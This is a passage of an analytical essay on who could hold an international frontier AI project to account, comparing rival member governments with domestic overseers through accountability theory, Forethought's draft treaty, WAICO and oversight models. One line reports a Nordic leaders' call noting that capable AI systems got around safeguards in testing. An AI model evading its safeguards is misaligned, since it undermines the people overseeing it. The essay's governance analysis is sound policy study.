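# Rival Governments or Citizens: Who Could Best Hold an International AI Project to Account

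## Accountability to citizens and accountability among governments

In an international AI project, several governments jointly own and oversee the building of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of their day. The usual alternative in policy debates is a national project, which a single government runs or directs, probably in secret.

Whoever controlled a powerful AI system could use it to spy on a population, break into foreign networks or keep a ruler in office, so somebody has to be able to notice abuse and impose consequences for it. If one government builds the system in a classified project, the only outsiders who can inspect it are that country's own legislators, judges and inspectors, who may not be free to tell the public what they learn. If several governments that distrust each other build it together, each has its own officials inside the project and its own reasons to find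 out what the others are doing. Part of the case for a joint project is that these governments would notice and deter abuse better than a domestic committee bound to secrecy. However, a joint project does not answer directly to any country's voters, courts or press.

A national AI project is under discussion in Washington. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, reports that a congressional commission on relations with China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, and that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy misleads policymakers in several ways but usefully draws attention to the danger of giving single individuals enormous responsibility. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and members of Congress have proposed legislation to limit that power for first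 strikes.

### Standards, information and sanctions

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability more narrowly than everyday speech, which applies the word to almost any restraint on the powerful. Under the paper's definition, some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met those standards, and to impose sanctions if they have not. Accountability therefore requires information as well as standards and sanctions. Both sides must also accept that the standards are legitimate and that the overseer is entitled to apply them.

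That leaves out much of what restrains governments. In the classical European balance of power, states held each other back by threatening force, yet none was meaningfully answerable to another. Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability from checks and balances. A presidential veto stops a decision before it takes effect, whereas impeachment punishes a president afterwards, though the prospect of it may well deter the abuse.

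Much of what member governments would do to one another in a joint project is closer to a veto than to accountability. Governments that block a training run by withholding their votes are using a check, whereas a governing board that dismisses the project's director for hiding test results is holding the director to account. Both restrain power, and both deserve credit in a comparison with a national project. But a veto can only stop what is put to a vote, and nobody would propose the abuses most worth fearing in a secret programme at a meeting. Members would have to discover those abuses afterwards and still be able to act on them.

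Grant and Keohane describe two long-standing models of who is entitled to hold the powerful to account. The delegation model gives this right to those who entrusted them with power, and the participation model gives it to the people their actions affect. An election inside a democracy satisfies both models, since the voters who confer power also live under the laws. An international institution can satisfy the first without the second. The World Bank answers to the governments that created and fund it, and by Grant and Keohane's account senior officials who severely antagonised the US government, such as its chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, had to resign. Poor people who live with the results of the Bank's loans have no such power over it. A joint AI project would be in much the same position, because its member governments could hold it to account but most of the people it affected, including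 everyone in the countries outside it, could not.

### Vertical, horizontal and diagonal

The standard terms for classifying overseers come from the study of new democracies. *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies* (O'Donnell 1998) describes countries, many of them in Latin America, that held reasonably fair elections but whose presidents disregarded legislatures and courts. These countries had what O'Donnell called vertical accountability, meaning that citizens could vote a government out, and a free press and free associations could denounce it between elections. They lacked horizontal accountability, which depends on state agencies that are "legally empowered—and factually willing and able" to act against unlawful conduct by other parts of the state. These agencies include courts, legislatures, audit offices and ombudsmen, and their actions can range from routine oversight to criminal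 penalties or impeachment.

O'Donnell added two observations that are relevant to any secret programme. First, an oversight agency can rarely do much alone. Its findings may move public opinion, but in major cases their effect depends on decisions by courts, or by a legislature prepared to impeach, so effective oversight requires a network of agencies. Second, horizontal accountability depends significantly on vertical accountability, because public opinion and an active press help keep the agencies at their work.

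O'Donnell was describing accountability within a single state. In a footnote, he expressly excludes the constraints that a government accepts in agreements with international agencies, because his subject was unlawful conduct and a dictatorship could accept such constraints as easily as a democracy. Calling it "horizontal accountability" when China and the United States inspect each other therefore extends the idea to a case that lacks a shared legal authority. An auditor and the ministry it audits are subject to the same constitution, and a court above them both can rule on which has overstepped. Rival states have no such court and no general legal authority to punish one another. O'Donnell's later article, *Accountability horizontal. La institucionalización legal de la desconfianza política* (2001), makes the point in its subtitle, which translates as "the legal institutionalisation of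 political mistrust". Rival governments would already mistrust each other, but the treaty that set up a joint project would have to create the legal institutions.

Scholars disputed the extension from the start. *Institutionalizing Horizontal Accountability* (Waldrauch, 1998) summarised the 1997 Vienna conference where O'Donnell presented the idea. Robert Pastor proposed there that the international community supplied a "third dimension" of accountability, with foreign election monitors as the main example. Andreas Schedler, the discussant, questioned whether it was simply a third dimension alongside the others, and Richard Sklar thought it almost impossible to define "the international community". Philippe Schmitter had argued earlier that horizontal accountability involves actors of roughly equal power. By that test, two great powers in a joint project might qualify, but a great power and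 a small ally would not.

Later writers on international organisations extended the term "horizontal accountability" in different directions. Koenig-Archibugi (2010), in *Accountability in transnational relations*, calls accountability horizontal when governments that have made commitments, for instance on arms control, review one another's compliance, and vertical when member states supervise the head of an organisation. Hirschmann (2018), in *Guarding the guards*, also treats member states' control of their own organisation as vertical, and notes that other authors use "horizontal" for oversight by third parties such as courts. These labels suit a study of who gives orders to whom inside an organisation. A comparison of rival governments and citizens needs to distinguish oversight by public authorities from oversight by the public. If horizontal accountability means oversight by public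 authorities, it covers both member governments supervising the project and member governments answering to each other.

Journalists and campaigners fit neither label neatly, since they hold no office and cannot vote a government out by themselves. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2017) places them in a separate category, diagonal accountability. A reporter who exposes a corrupt politician cannot remove the politician, but can prompt party leaders to withdraw their support or voters to act on the story. O'Donnell's simpler scheme, which puts the press and civil society on the vertical side, is enough for most of the comparison here. The indirect role of the press still matters, though, because secrecy deprives journalists of the information they need to prompt others to act.

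### What the overseers would have to watch

A joint project contains several possible wrongdoers, and an arrangement that restrains one of them may do nothing about another.

The project's own staff and leaders are probably the easiest to restrain. Grant and Keohane judge multilateral organisations to be the most accountable power-holders in world politics, contrary to their reputation, because states supervise them closely. Governments sit on the executive board, provide the money and can force out the head. Internal watchdogs have a poorer record. *Horizontal Accountability in Intergovernmental Organizations* (Grigorescu 2008) examined the oversight offices that many of these organisations have set up. The scandal over the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Program in Iraq had already shown how little independence such offices had from the top administrators whose work they reviewed. The study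 traces this partly to a flawed domestic model that the negotiators started from, and partly to states and officials who intentionally weakened the offices further. Member governments therefore do not always want effective oversight, even of people who work for them.

The lead state, the member with the largest share of the votes, staff or data centres, is much harder to hold to account. Grant and Keohane find that very powerful states face little outside constraint except the disapproval of their peers and damage to their reputation. They cite the Iraq war of 2003, when France, Germany and Russia tried to deny the United States legitimacy for its attack but the United States remained largely immune from sanctions. Their main exception is the World Trade Organization, whose rulings bind even strong states. They also observe that in trade, sanctions by individual countries can work among relative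 equals. A joint AI project with one dominant host would lack that equality, and the host's police and soldiers would also control the site of the computers.

Any of the smaller member governments could also copy the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run them with enough computing power. It could turn its share of the system against its own opposition, or keep a second programme hidden at home. The nearest existing practice for holding members to account is peer review among governments, which tends to lack force. Koenig-Archibugi gives the example of the International Labour Organization, whose conventions bind the states that ratify them but rely on peer review and on a committee that publicises the worst breaches. Publicity is hard to use as a penalty when the facts of the breach are classified.

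There is a fair amount of evidence that governments keep an international secretariat honest, but it does not show whether they could restrain the United States or China inside the same organisation.

### Information, motive, sanction, and on whose behalf

To compare such different overseers, we need to ask the same questions about each. Does the overseer learn what the project did? Does it have a reason to object? Can it impose a penalty? Whom is it acting for when it does?

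Information and sanctions are both part of the definition of accountability. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (Keohane 2003) had already named them as the two basic conditions. Grant and Keohane expect information to be easier to obtain in world politics, because so many parties have an interest in spreading it. They call sanctions the weak point, since only the powerful can apply them. However, their optimism about information rests on open sources and modern communications, so it does not apply well to a guarded data centre.

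Motive should be considered separately because overseers with full information and ample powers often do nothing. O'Donnell's definition requires agencies that are "willing" as well as able, and he admits that their incentives to resist a president are not obvious. Distrust between governments might give overseers that incentive. Grant and Keohane write of informal networks of officials from different countries, such as central bankers or antiterrorist units, that "diversity among the parties is a precondition for constraint". Without it, they think overseers are more likely to collude by overlooking one another's abuses or sharing in the gains. Judging whether rivalry is enough to prevent collusion requires formal models and historical evidence.

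Advocates of mutual suspicion are most likely to skip the fourth question. At the Vienna conference, Marc Plattner said that accountability is morally neutral and that officials can be perfectly accountable to a tyrant. A government watching a joint project applies its own standards, which may have little to do with the rights of the people the project affects. If the lead state used the shared system to track dissidents in a third country, a rival member might expose this to embarrass the lead state, or it might just as well ask for the same privilege in exchange for its silence.

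If the rival does speak up, the dissidents benefit from what *Accountability in an unequal world* (Rubenstein 2007) calls surrogate accountability, a second-best form for people too weak to sanction the powerful themselves. Such help can be real, but Koenig-Archibugi points out that it is usually hard to tell a genuine surrogate from an actor promoting its own interests, and that the weak cannot punish a surrogate who lets them down. A legislator on a secret committee at least faces voters at the next election, even if the voters cannot know what the legislator did on the committee.

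### Choosing the comparison

That last qualification is why the comparison has to be with classified oversight, the review of secret programmes by people who may not report to the public. Any international body would look remote beside open democratic government, where a free press reports on ministers and courts sit in public. *The scope of accountability of international organisations* (2025) describes such bodies as several steps detached from the constituencies that entrusted them with power. But a secret national project would not offer its citizens open government either. Voters cannot punish what they never hear about, and journalists cannot easily raise the alarm. If O'Donnell is right that horizontal accountability depends on vertical accountability, the legislators and inspectors who can still review the project also have less support.

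Domestic overseers still have advantages that foreign delegates lack. They work under one constitution, can cut budgets, and have courts that can enforce their orders. This holds only where legislators and judges are independent of the executive, so a national project in a one-party state would have much less domestic oversight to lose. Even good domestic oversight does little for foreigners. Grant and Keohane stress that even democratic states are biased in how they treat noncitizens, and that the mechanisms that make a government responsive to its own people can work against everyone else. A foreign government on the board might be the only overseer with any reason to raise noncitizens' concerns.

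It also matters which governments are on the board. Allies may find it easier to agree on access and to trust each other with secrets, but they have less reason to look for wrongdoing and more to lose from a quarrel. Rivals have more reason to look, but their rivalry will also lead each to hide what it can from the other. The claim about mutual suspicion applies to rivals, so a project among close allies would be only a weak test of it, although allies do sometimes object to each other's conduct, as they did over Iraq in 2003.

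Finally, governments could leave development to private companies and regulate them. A joint project might be more accountable than a secret national one but still less accountable than regulated companies, though that depends heavily on the regulation. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes the commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 as only "morally binding". It left audits to the companies' own boards and named no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions, so it is barely accountability on Grant and Keohane's definition. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sketches a far more demanding plan, in which all AI research is public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, while humanity delays AI smarter than people in every way until 2040. Outsiders could then read the research themselves,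 which a secret project, whether national or joint, would not allow.

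## Who would check whom in proposed and existing international AI bodies

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published one of the more specific plans for a joint project, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The plan comes with a draft treaty in plain English, so readers can work out which governments could stop which decisions. Forethought calls the plan work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

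In this plan, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. Nine countries would found the project. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced computer chips. The members would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI and then superintelligence, and would stop training frontier models for AI research anywhere else. The template is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation.

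### The case for a coalition

Forethought expects a joint project to put more constraints on any single country than a project run by the US government alone would, and so to lower the risk of a dictatorship built on AI. It also expects more bureaucracy and more places where secrets could leak. It argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy.

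One safeguard is mutual suspicion, since each country will fear that the others will disempower it and so will insist on checks and balances when the project is set up. Forethought's companion note *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that if one member government becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. This matters a great deal to Forethought because it thinks the first project to build AGI might gain a large enough lead to become, in effect, a world government.

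The other reason is that few leaders of democracies want authoritarian rule, so the median leader in a group of them is much less likely to want it than one leader picked at random. Suppose that each of nine leaders independently has a one-in-ten chance of wanting it. If each had one vote, the chance that would-be autocrats made up a majority would be less than one in a thousand. However, this works only if votes are roughly equal. Forethought gives the United States 52% of them, so on any question settled by simple majority the American president is the median voter, and the chance goes back to one in ten. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since political movements often spread from one democracy to another.

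*AGI and World Government* cites a survey to support limiting control to democracies. Across 24 countries, 64% of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good for their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. The gap is large, but the survey measures citizens' views rather than their leaders' intentions, and 31% is still a substantial share of voters.

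### What the votes could do

Under Forethought's plan, votes would be based on equity, the share of the project that each investor owns. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among these countries and half according to population. Countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries would get votes.

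A simple majority would settle most questions. The United States could therefore pass or block any ordinary proposal by itself, even if every other government joined and voted the other way.

The plan requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founders for major decisions. Six of the nine founders must therefore agree, so any four could block a decision. For example, Canada, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands could together stop the release of a model that the United States wanted to deploy. This rule would constrain the United States, and Forethought gives it as the main reason to think American power would be limited on the most important decisions.

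But the founders' test is missing from the draft treaty, which says only that major decisions need two-thirds of the vote share. Whether that restrains the United States depends on how much of the equity carries votes:

| Equity that carries votes | Total votes | US share of votes | Could the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52% | No, it needs nearly 15 more |
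| All except the 23% open to buyers | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

Under the draft, companies "do not get voting rights". If companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 remaining votes, just over two-thirds. It would have the same share on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%, unless unsold shares counted. It is unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and many of these countries would not be members. If that 10% carries no votes either, the United States would have an even larger share of the vote.

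In the 77-vote case, the American share would drop below two-thirds if governments bought more than one percentage point of the 23%. Forethought would encourage China to join, though not as a founder, because it presumes Washington would refuse anything more. If China bought the full 23% and every share carried a vote, China and the eight smaller founders would together hold 38%, enough to block a major decision. Under the treaty's rule, a rival's purchase would therefore restrain Washington more than the allies' founding seats do. However, excluding a willing applicant is itself a major decision, so with 77 votes in play, the United States could keep out a buyer whose votes would end its control.

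Major decisions under the treaty also include amending it and enforcing its rules. If the United States held two-thirds of the votes, it could rewrite the treaty alone. With a smaller share it would still be safe from punishment, because the other members could never cast more than 48% of the votes against it, and the draft has no rule suspending the vote of a member accused of a breach. In the terms used earlier, the smaller founders might have a check on the United States but could not hold it to account, though they could sanction one another if the United States agreed.

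The list of major decisions omits several questions that bear on abuse. Members may train a model outside the project with more than 10^27 computing operations if the organisation approves and they accept oversight to verify that the model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. Neither that approval nor a change in the threshold counts as a major decision, so the American majority could approve an American training run. The timing of a model's deployment is a major decision, but the draft does not define deployment, so an intelligence agency might not need anyone's consent to use an unreleased model inside the project.

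The draft is short and its author might well correct these omissions, so they shouldn't be given too much weight. But they all favour the lead state, whose government would also have to approve a real treaty.

### Switches and split weights

Since the other founders could not outvote the United States, Forethought gives them physical means of stopping it. Half of the project's data centres would be on American soil and half in other founding countries. All would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. Forethought is particularly concerned here that the United States might take full control of the data centres once AGI existed.

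Only the rule for unlocking the weights gives the United States no special position. Four founders could keep the weights locked against Washington's wishes. Six could unlock them without Washington, and they would have half of the computing power on their own territory to run the model. The plan leaves open whether one leader could trigger the kill switches alone. If so, a single founding government could halt the work, or threaten to halt it to extract concessions unrelated to abuse.

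The kill switches and split weights would let governments punish misuse but give them very little information about it. A prime minister would have to learn that someone was misusing the system before deciding to shut it down, and the plan does not specify which foreign officials could read the logs, question the staff or see what the model was working on. The draft treaty provides for verification only of what members train outside the project. It is a technical question whether inspectors could detect misuse inside the project, and whether the switches would work against a host that controlled the building. The draft treaty also does not include either device, so the smaller founders would have to negotiate for them again.

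Those governments would have some leverage outside the voting rules. Forethought says they could press the United States to negotiate by threatening to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI, bar their citizens from working on American projects, or build a rival system. It advises them to form a coalition first and negotiate as a group so that they can act as a more meaningful check. It also concedes that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would still control "the vast majority of what happens". That control makes the plan easier for Washington to accept, but it also reduces how much the allies could restrain the United States.

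The leverage might not last, either. Members would replace the treaty within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. If AGI gave its host the kind of lead that Forethought considers possible, the allies could be renegotiating their rights when their chips and markets mattered least. *AGI and World Government* points to another drawback. Countries outside a purely American project could threaten war or cut off chip components to preserve the balance of power. These measures would be somewhat less likely to work against a coalition, which would have more military power, could contain the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside. Joining would therefore give allies votes inside the project but reduce outside pressure on the lead state.

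Citizens have almost no formal role in these arrangements. Individuals could buy equity and share in the profits, but not vote. The draft treaty does not mention a parliament, a court, an ombudsman or any duty to publish. Members would, however, constrain the AI's written specification so that it was not loyal to any single country or person, and they would promise countries in good standing not to use AI to violate national sovereignty or persecute people. Nobody outside the project could enforce those promises. Voters in the member countries could still vote out their own governments if they found out what those governments had agreed to.

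### Shareholders and separate laboratories

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more corporations build AGI under rules set by a government, with stronger corporate governance, wide international shareholding and protection against expropriation. He calls the model very imperfect but argues that it would be more inclusive and practical than one modeled on the Manhattan Project or Intelsat, especially if AGI is near. People and governments around the world could own part of the project without waiting for a treaty.

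Foreign shareholders would have some of the information and powers an overseer needs. Companies normally have to give investors regular accounts, and investors can vote out directors or sue. But investors care mainly about the value of their shares, which abuse might increase. If the host government seized the company or ordered it to help with surveillance, the shareholders would have to seek a remedy largely in that government's courts.

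*AGI and World Government* objects more broadly to private development because corporate governance was not designed to control political power. Once AGI existed, a chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. But the note also considers a company the least likely of the possible developers to become a world government, because its own government has far more force and can step in. Bostrom's model therefore still depends on someone watching the host government.

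In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues for a multilateral network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories that would develop safe AI and defences against dangerous systems. He wants several laboratories because one alone would be a single point of failure. It could make a catastrophic mistake, or someone could capture it and use its systems to take power.

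A network of laboratories deals with concentration more directly than Forethought's voting shares do. No host would have all the machines, and scientists in each laboratory could understand the others' work, which few diplomats on a governing board could do. But there would be more sites from which someone could steal a model, a weakness Forethought sees in any project with many members. If each laboratory depended on its host government for money and protection, the network could also become a set of national projects that exchange results only when it suits them.

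### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments have founded one new intergovernmental AI organisation in 2026, and it does not build frontier AI. China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Pakistan, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 as countries of the Global South. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an account from a European standards office in China, lists 37 members after eight more countries joined, including Iran and Vietnam. The list does not include the United States or any of the other eight founders in Forethought's proposal.

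Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, went through the agreement article by article. The agreement creates two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum, and the Council decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

China would have far less formal power in WAICO than the United States would have in Forethought's project. It would have one vote and no veto. With 29 members, a quorum would be 20, and if only 20 attended, 14 votes could carry a decision (Magliveras says 13, which is just short of two-thirds). If all 37 members attended and voted, 13 could block a proposal, and 25 could pass one over China's objection.

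The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, so the first Council could be tiny. Magliveras warns that with three members, a single vote in favour might be enough. This could happen if only two attended and one abstained. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first to approve the agreement, which by then had 38 founding members. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November, according to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) for the Russian news service Vesti. The two governments best placed to shape the early rules are therefore close partners.

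Equal votes would matter little here because members would have nothing dangerous to vote on. The functions Magliveras lists are all civilian: matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, coordinating standards and strategies, encouraging open-source development, promoting global governance and cooperating with other organisations. The list includes no inspections or penalties, so Brazil or Indonesia would gain no right to send anyone into a Chinese laboratory. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report on the organisation's three priorities by China's state news agency, 新华社, says that joining will not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development.

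Members would also find it hard to put pressure on China, the host. SESEC notes that most of them have limited technological capabilities, and many are joining to get access to AI that China is well placed to provide. A government that hopes to get cheap models and training from China has a reason to keep quiet about how China uses its own AI. Any member can leave with a year's notice, but leaving would probably hurt that member more than it would hurt China.

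WAICO's Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, but SESEC mentions no equivalent for campaigners or journalists. Companies and individuals can give the organisation money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. The agreement therefore lets a company support WAICO but gives the people affected by that company's systems no way to complain.

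WAICO does have the advantage of broader membership. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said at the launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Forethought's nine founders are such a handful, and Forethought itself calls the group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. It accepts this because it doubts that the United States would give up more power. WAICO gives a seat to many of the countries left out, but it has no frontier project for them to oversee.

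### Calls and declarations

Other governments have tried to influence frontier developers without creating a new organisation. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It warns of serious risks to safety and security and says capable AI systems have recently got around safeguards in testing. The Finnish presidency's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including those of Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands.

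These governments have a strong motive to watch the leading AI powers, since they would live with the consequences of a frontier system they did not control. Most have little leverage over a developer. The Netherlands is an exception because of its place in the chip supply chain, which is also why Forethought proposes it as a founder.

The Paris declaration of 9 November also included companies. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) describes a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe, secure and widely available. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

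Shared warnings would give governments information they might not otherwise get, and they could act on it under their own laws. But the developer would usually be the first to know of an incident. A pledge to report works best for accidents, which a company may want help with, and worst for deliberate misuse by the company or by the government that protects it.

The United Nations has the widest membership but, so far, little authority over AI. It has set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Magliveras expects neither to lead to binding law. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with many members outside the European Union, concluded a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By Magliveras's count in August 2026, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified. The treaty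 also lets its parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and a government would almost certainly describe a secret AI project that way.

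## Why rivals might watch well, and why they might not

Forethought argues that fearful members would insist on checks and balances, which is a prediction about how governments would bargain over the treaty. It is harder to show that they would keep monitoring the project for years afterwards, at their own expense and against the lead state's wishes.

The argument that rivals would watch well has four premises, and the simplest is about motive. If the lead state secretly used a frontier model against a fellow member, that member could lose its military secrets, its markets or its independence. A legislator on a domestic intelligence committee usually has less at stake. Deeks (2016) argues in *Checks and Balances from Abroad* that members of the US Congress have little incentive to carry out oversight that does not advance their constituents' interests. They also have small staffs, limited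 technical expertise and few ways to learn about secret programmes except from the agencies that run them.

A rival government has its own intelligence service and AI researchers, so it depends less on what the project chooses to disclose. Foreign experts have exposed secret programmes before. In 2010, Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow security company, helped identify Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear programme and reportedly built by the United States and Israel. Deeks points out that every member of Congress can learn from such reports about operations that the executive would probably have disclosed only to the leaders of the intelligence committees. But security companies can find malware because it has to run on other people's computers, whereas a model that analyses intercepted messages inside a guarded data centre might leave no trace outside the building.

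The third premise is that national delegates are independent of the project. Its director can promote or dismiss the project's own auditors but not a Dutch or Japanese delegate, whose career depends on a ministry at home.

Finally, a rival can withdraw something the project needs, such as chips, staff or access to a market. In one of Deeks's examples from intelligence work, Britain refused to let the United States use its airbases or airspace for renditions, which are secret transfers of terrorism suspects between countries. In another, Germany told its domestic intelligence service not to give American officials information that would help them find and use force against German citizens. These refusals applied before an operation could begin, whereas domestic review of intelligence often comes afterwards.

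The argument needs all four premises to hold for the same government at the same time, but they are in some tension. A government that relied on the project for its best AI would have a strong reason to worry about abuse, but would also lose a great deal by leaving. Deeks concedes that anyone who thinks the United States is powerful enough not to need its smaller partners will doubt that they can restrain it.

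### Madison without a constitution

The classic statement of this argument is James Madison's *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788 during the debate over ratifying the US Constitution. Madison thought written limits on each branch of government would not be enough. The people running each branch needed "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He also wanted each branch to have as little control as possible over the appointment and pay of the others' members. Foreign delegates would meet those two conditions better than most domestic inspectors do.

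Rival states have no common constitution, but this matters less for enforcement than it might seem. In this essay, Madison expected the branches to keep each other in place through "their mutual relations" rather than relying on an authority above them. Sovereign states could do the same if each had enough power to defend itself.

Madison wanted officials' personal interests to be "connected with the constitutional rights of the place". A senator who resists a president's encroachment in order to protect the Senate's powers also protects the separation of powers, even if the senator is not especially virtuous. But a delegate who protects Japan's interests does not automatically protect the rules of a joint project, since Japan might sometimes gain by breaking them. A treaty could narrow this gap by giving each member rights that it would hate to lose. For example, if every founder had its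 own right to read the project's logs, Japan would have a selfish reason to object when the host cut off South Korea's access, because Japan's own access might be next.

Madison also admitted that the branches could not have equal power to defend themselves. The legislature would predominate in a republic, so his remedy was to divide it into two chambers. The members of a joint project could apply a similar remedy to the United States by dividing what it controlled, for instance by putting half of the data centres outside the country, as Forethought suggests.

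The most serious problem is that Madison never meant rivalry to work alone. He called dependence on the people the primary control on government, and the rivalry between branches one of the "auxiliary precautions". All the branches would ultimately draw their authority from the same public, whereas the members of a joint project would have separate publics, and an authoritarian member would hardly depend on its public at all. A better parallel is Madison's account of American federalism, in which the state and federal governments control each other while each also controls itself. A project among democracies could have that double security if national parliaments supervised their delegates. So *The Federalist 51* supports adding oversight by rival governments to domestic accountability, but gives little support to replacing domestic accountability with it.

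### Inspections and complaints

Even a highly motivated overseer has to choose how to monitor. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished "police patrols", in which Congress actively inspects agencies' work, from "fire alarms", in which it sets up procedures that let others complain. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) summarises the case for alarms. Interest groups do the work of finding out what an agency has done, so Congress can look inactive without having given up control. Officials who expect complaints may also behave better.

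A joint project could use both patrols and alarms. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a form of patrol, with specialised internal auditors and a team that estimates the probability of catastrophe at each development checkpoint and is separate from the people who manage the risks. An alarm could come from a Canadian engineer on loan to the project who noticed unexplained computing jobs and told Ottawa, which then raised them with the board.

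Alarms work best when victims know what has happened to them. A farmer who wrongly loses a subsidy will notice and write to a member of Congress, but a dissident whose messages an AI system has read may never find out. Deeks observes that alarms are less common in national security because intelligence work is secret. A secret AI project would therefore depend heavily on patrols, which need funding.

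It would also matter who sounded the alarm. Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, notes that alarms come from groups that an agency's decisions affect, which is a problem for anyone relying on their reports. Cameron and Gordon describe two ways this can go wrong. First, people complain when an official wrongly denies them a benefit but stay quiet when an official wrongly grants one, just as students dispute only the grades they think are too low. Second, a judge who dissents too readily may teach the Supreme Court to ignore those dissents. In a joint project, Germany might protest if Britain received extra computing time but say nothing about a similar favour to itself. If the United States and China were both members and accused each other at every meeting, the rest of the board might stop listening to either.

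Cameron and Gordon are more hopeful about challengers in elections, who have every reason to search an incumbent's record for misconduct. They find that a challenger's accusations can be extremely informative, but with the "enormous caveat" that voters must be able to verify them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss them as fake, and voters will often disregard them. A rival government is in much the same position. It will search hard for abuse, but others will discount its reports unless they can check them. If it learned of the abuse from a spy, it might be unwilling to reveal how it knew.

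### A worked example with nine members

A simple calculation shows how important it is to be able to share proof. Suppose, purely for illustration, that nine governments each monitor a joint project and each has a 30% chance of detecting a particular abuse by the project's staff. If they work independently, the chance that all nine miss it is 0.7 to the ninth power, or about 4%, so there is about a 96% chance that at least one detects it.

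But one government may not be able to do much. Under Forethought's plan, for example, it takes four founders to block a major decision, and the chance that at least four of the nine notice an abuse separately is only 27%. That figure applies if each government believes only what it has found for itself, but the chance that enough of them know rises to 96% if the first to notice can prove the abuse to the others.

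This difference also affects deterrence. Suppose officials weigh the gain from an abuse against the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. At a 96% chance, a penalty slightly larger than the gain would deter them, but at 27% it would have to be nearly four times the gain.

The calculation also assumes that each government has its own source of information, which is doubtful for the five of Forethought's founders that belong to the Five Eyes. The table shows the results if those five, or all nine, share a single source, with each source still having a 30% chance of revealing the abuse.

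| Who is watching | At least one notices | At least four notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nine members with separate sources | 96% | 27% |
| Eight members with separate sources, because the ninth is the culprit | 94% | 19% |
| Nine members, five of whom share one source | 83% | 31% |
| Nine members who all share one source | 30% | 30% |

Sharing a source makes it much more likely that everyone misses the abuse. It also makes it slightly more likely that four members notice, because members who share a source learn of the abuse together. That could be a reasonable trade if the source were very good. But if the lead state controlled the source, it could falsify what all nine members saw. Nine delegations reading the same logs on the lead state's computers, for example, would in effect be a single monitor.

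### When each member leaves it to the others

The example so far assumes that all nine governments monitor the project. They might not, because monitoring costs money and may start a quarrel with the lead state, while any government can benefit from what another finds. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this kind of situation, in which one volunteer is enough to help the whole group but everyone would rather someone else volunteered.

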